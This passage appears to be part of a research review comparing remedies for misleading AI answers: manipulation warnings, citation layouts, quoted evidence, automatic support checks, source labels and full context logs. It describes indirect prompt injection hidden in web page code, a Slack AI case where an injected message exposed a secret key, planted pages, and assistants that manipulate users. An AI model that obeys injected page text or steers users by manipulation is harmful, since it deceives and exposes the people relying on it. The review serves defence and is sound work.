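This is a large effect, but the test conditions were close to ideal. The tags were based on the assistant's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. A real warning system would have only the conversation. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text, its agreement with human labels was close to chance (a kappa of 0.11 at best). The two human labelers agreed only moderately with each other.

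Every participant also talked with a manipulative assistant. Without an honest one for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the warnings helped people tell manipulative advice from honest advice or made them distrust any advice that came with a warning.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a separate AI model to read the conversation and detect manipulation. Simple warnings at the moment of manipulation cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Requiring people to write a response to each warning gave no clear extra benefit, and teaching them about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect. These figures are rough because each group had only about 30 people. The people who resisted more did not flag more messages or report greater awareness.

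The timing and detail of a warning seem to affect how well it works. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that general reminders that AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. Information about where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. For planted pages, a useful warning would have to be about the sources, since the answer's tone may be ordinary.

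### Changing where citations appear

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested whether the layout of citations matters. They had 394 people research a disputed question with a chatbot, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw each source's title, website and a snippet of its text in one of four layouts:

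- a list that opened with a click
- cards that popped up when the mouse moved over a citation
- a list at the end of each answer
- a sidebar that lined up each source with the text citing it

People moved the mouse over sources about 25 times with the sidebar or the list at the end, compared with about four or five times with the other layouts. Some of this movement was probably accidental, because sources that are always visible take up more of the screen. Clicks were rare in every layout, ranging from 0.32 per person with the pop-up cards to 0.85 with the list that people had to open.

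The layouts had little effect on how credible people found the assistant, though the sidebar did relatively better as the number of citations grew. The sidebar was the only layout that significantly increased people's agreement with the position they were researching. If that result holds up, a sidebar could make a planted page more persuasive too.

The evidence for it is weak, though. The analysis allowed each layout's effect to vary with the number of citations. Unless He and Liu rescaled that number, the sidebar's estimated effect on agreement, 1.89, is for a conversation with no citations at all. The estimate falls by 0.06 with each citation, so it would reach zero at about 31:

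1.89 − 0.06 × 31 ≈ 0

The decline was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how the sidebar affects agreement in a conversation with a typical number of citations.

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), a similar experiment with 372 people, found more favorable results for the sidebar. It compared the same four layouts but had no group without sources. As the number of citations rose, people with the sidebar wrote essays that software scored higher for critical thinking than essays written with the other layouts. Participants had to cite at least four sources and watch a video on how to inspect them, so they couldn't ignore the citations the way most readers do.

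Neither experiment included planted pages, so the sidebar might make readers more critical of a bad source or more likely to believe it.

### Quoted passages beside each claim

An assistant could also show the exact words that support each claim, so readers don't have to search a long page. Ordinary software can confirm that a quote appears in the source by matching the text. The reader then only has to decide whether the quote supports the claim.

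In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, people tended to prefer excerpts because they take less effort to check. One liked that an excerpt shows "exactly which part was taken from the source." There were only eight interviewees, but the idea fits the results of Irons and colleagues. Their participants checked claims faster with three relevant paragraphs than with a full article, and were about as accurate.

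Getting models to choose good quotes is harder. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and attach a quote to every claim. The table shows the results for three of the models, as shares of all the claims each one made.

| Model | Had a genuine quote | Quote at least partly supported the claim | Quote fully supported the claim |
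|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately, but most of its quotes left out part of the claim. A quote might name a drug, for example, but not the dose. The missing support was usually in the guideline sections the model had read. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for better quotes, the rate of full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

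Quotes found after the answer is written may not be the best evidence for its claims. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that the passage most similar to a claim is not always the one that best supports it.

Making evidence easier to see doesn't always make readers more careful. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers, some of which highlighted the facts they drew on. Highlighting saved about 15 seconds per answer but made students more likely to accept the answer. In contrast, Irons and colleagues found that people who saw the evidence in separate paragraphs were slightly too skeptical, accepting 64.7% of answers when about 70% were correct. Perhaps readers take highlighting as a sign that someone has already checked the answer, but compare the answer with the evidence themselves when the passage is separate.

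The main drawback of quotes is the attention readers need to compare each one with its claim. Quotes may also discourage people from opening the page, where they might learn who wrote it. A quote from a planted page will match the claim very well, because the claim came from that page.

### Automatic support checks

A second model can also compare each claim with the cited page and mark unsupported claims for the reader.

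Such checks catch errors but also raise false alarms. Agnoli and colleagues compared their grading software with people, who considered at least 13 of the 46 statements it rejected to be supported. If readers saw that many false alarms, they might start to ignore the warnings.

False reassurance could be worse. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw AI explanations accepted the most wrong answers. The researchers told them that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. These people also rated their trust in the AI that wrote the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among people who saw the paragraphs. This is a harsh test because an honest checker would have objected more often, but it shows how readily people accept a second AI's approval.

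One interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* took a "high confidence" label to mean that the system had already verified its answer, so she didn't need to. A company could avoid this by marking only the claims that fail verification, but readers might then assume that every unmarked claim is true.

People who check sources as part of their work may be more careful. Eleven people tried *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool that checks whether the references in a scientific paper support its claims. They found it useful but were wary of accepting a "supported" verdict without reviewing it, and said they would recheck a "not supported" one.

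An automatic checker takes little of the reader's attention, but it has to read the answer and its sources. If another company runs the checker, private emails or files may have to leave the user's systems. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a freely downloadable model for their detector partly so that a future version could run on the user's device.

### Labels for who is behind a source

A label could show readers what kind of organization published a page and whether that organization has a stake in the answer. In the water heater example, the label "published by the maker of this heater" would be more useful than a link to an official-looking comparison page.

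Readers can't easily tell from an answer whether its sources are trustworthy. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that answers with questionable sources were just as fluent, relevant and suitably broad as others. It also reports that public services rarely show how trustworthy their sources are or record whether those sources would pass an expert's review.

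An application could use a list of known websites to label each source by type, but a label based on the website may not describe who wrote the source. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimated that about 16% of the sources cited by AI search engines on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated. Some of these were on US government websites, including PubMed Central, an archive of research papers. A "government" label on a paper there would describe the archive, not the researchers who wrote the paper.

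Labeling who controls a page is even harder. The most useful label for coordinated planted pages would be something like "same author as sources 2 and 3," but their author tries to hide that connection. The made-up customers and experts who praised the Apollo 9 wristband would have received ordinary labels.

Even accurate labels may not change what people do. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning roughly doubled the detection score, but lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The reported standard errors are consistent with anything from a 1-point increase to a 12-point decrease. Those labels were on products rather than sources, and the assistant kept promoting the books. Labels on sources might work better, but they would also be easier to overlook. In *AI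 summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20% of participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether the search page they had seen included an AI summary.

Labels take only a moment to read. The privacy risk is mainly to publishers, since identifying who controls every page could expose people with good reasons to write anonymously, such as patients or whistleblowers.

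### A record of everything the model read

The first three remedies deal mainly with the pages an answer cites. To cover uncited material, the application could record everything that entered the model's context, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and the text of every page or file, and note which sources the answer cited. An injected instruction couldn't remove its own page from this record. In the Slack AI case, the record would have included the attacker's message.

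The record needs to include the text as the model received it, not just a list of links. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, studied instructions that people had placed in web pages for AI systems and found that about 70% were in parts of the code that browsers don't display. Many of the rest were hidden with visual tricks. Someone who opened the page would probably see nothing odd. Keeping the text also helps if the page later changes.

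The record should also include text added by the software. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), which compares coding systems, found that an AI agent called Antigravity added instructions that the user could neither see nor control. Companies may not want to reveal such instructions, to protect their work or to avoid helping attackers.

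There is little evidence on how well such records work in practice. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do scientific research, reports that released systems seldom expose the intermediate material needed to check their results. It also describes a proposal for such systems to log the steps behind each claim and for a program to check the claims against the log. The program had not been built or tested when it was proposed.

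Few readers would go through a full record of what an assistant read. If it read 20 pages of 1,000 words each, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 83 minutes to read them all. Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their display on 12 people. It included a panel listing every manipulative tactic found so far, but people rarely used it and described the amount of information as overwhelming. They preferred short tags that they could open for more detail.

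A record would therefore be most useful to investigators and to software that searches it for suspicious instructions. A company could also use the record to measure which pages influenced the answer, and show readers only any influential page that the answer didn't cite. In the water heater example, that could be the manufacturer's page.

The most serious drawback of keeping complete records is the risk to privacy. A complete record of the Slack AI conversation would have included the employee's secret key. Companies could limit the risk by deleting records after a few weeks or storing them only on the user's device, but then an investigator might not have them when someone discovered a problem.

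The table shows what each remedy could reveal if it worked as intended and someone looked at the result.

| Remedy | Unsupported claim | Unfaithful citation | Planted page | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted passages | Yes, if the reader compares the quote with the claim | No | Rarely, because the quote matches the claim | Only if it led to a claim without a matching quote |
| Automatic support check | Usually, with some false alarms | No | No, if the page supports the claim | Only if it led to an unsupported claim |
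| Labels for source type and control | No | No | Sometimes, if the answer cites the page and its owner is known | Rarely |
| Record of everything the model read | Yes, if someone compares the claim with the recorded text | Yes, if the model never received the cited page; otherwise only with a test of influence | It shows that the model read the page, but not that someone planted it | Yes, if a person or program finds it in the text |
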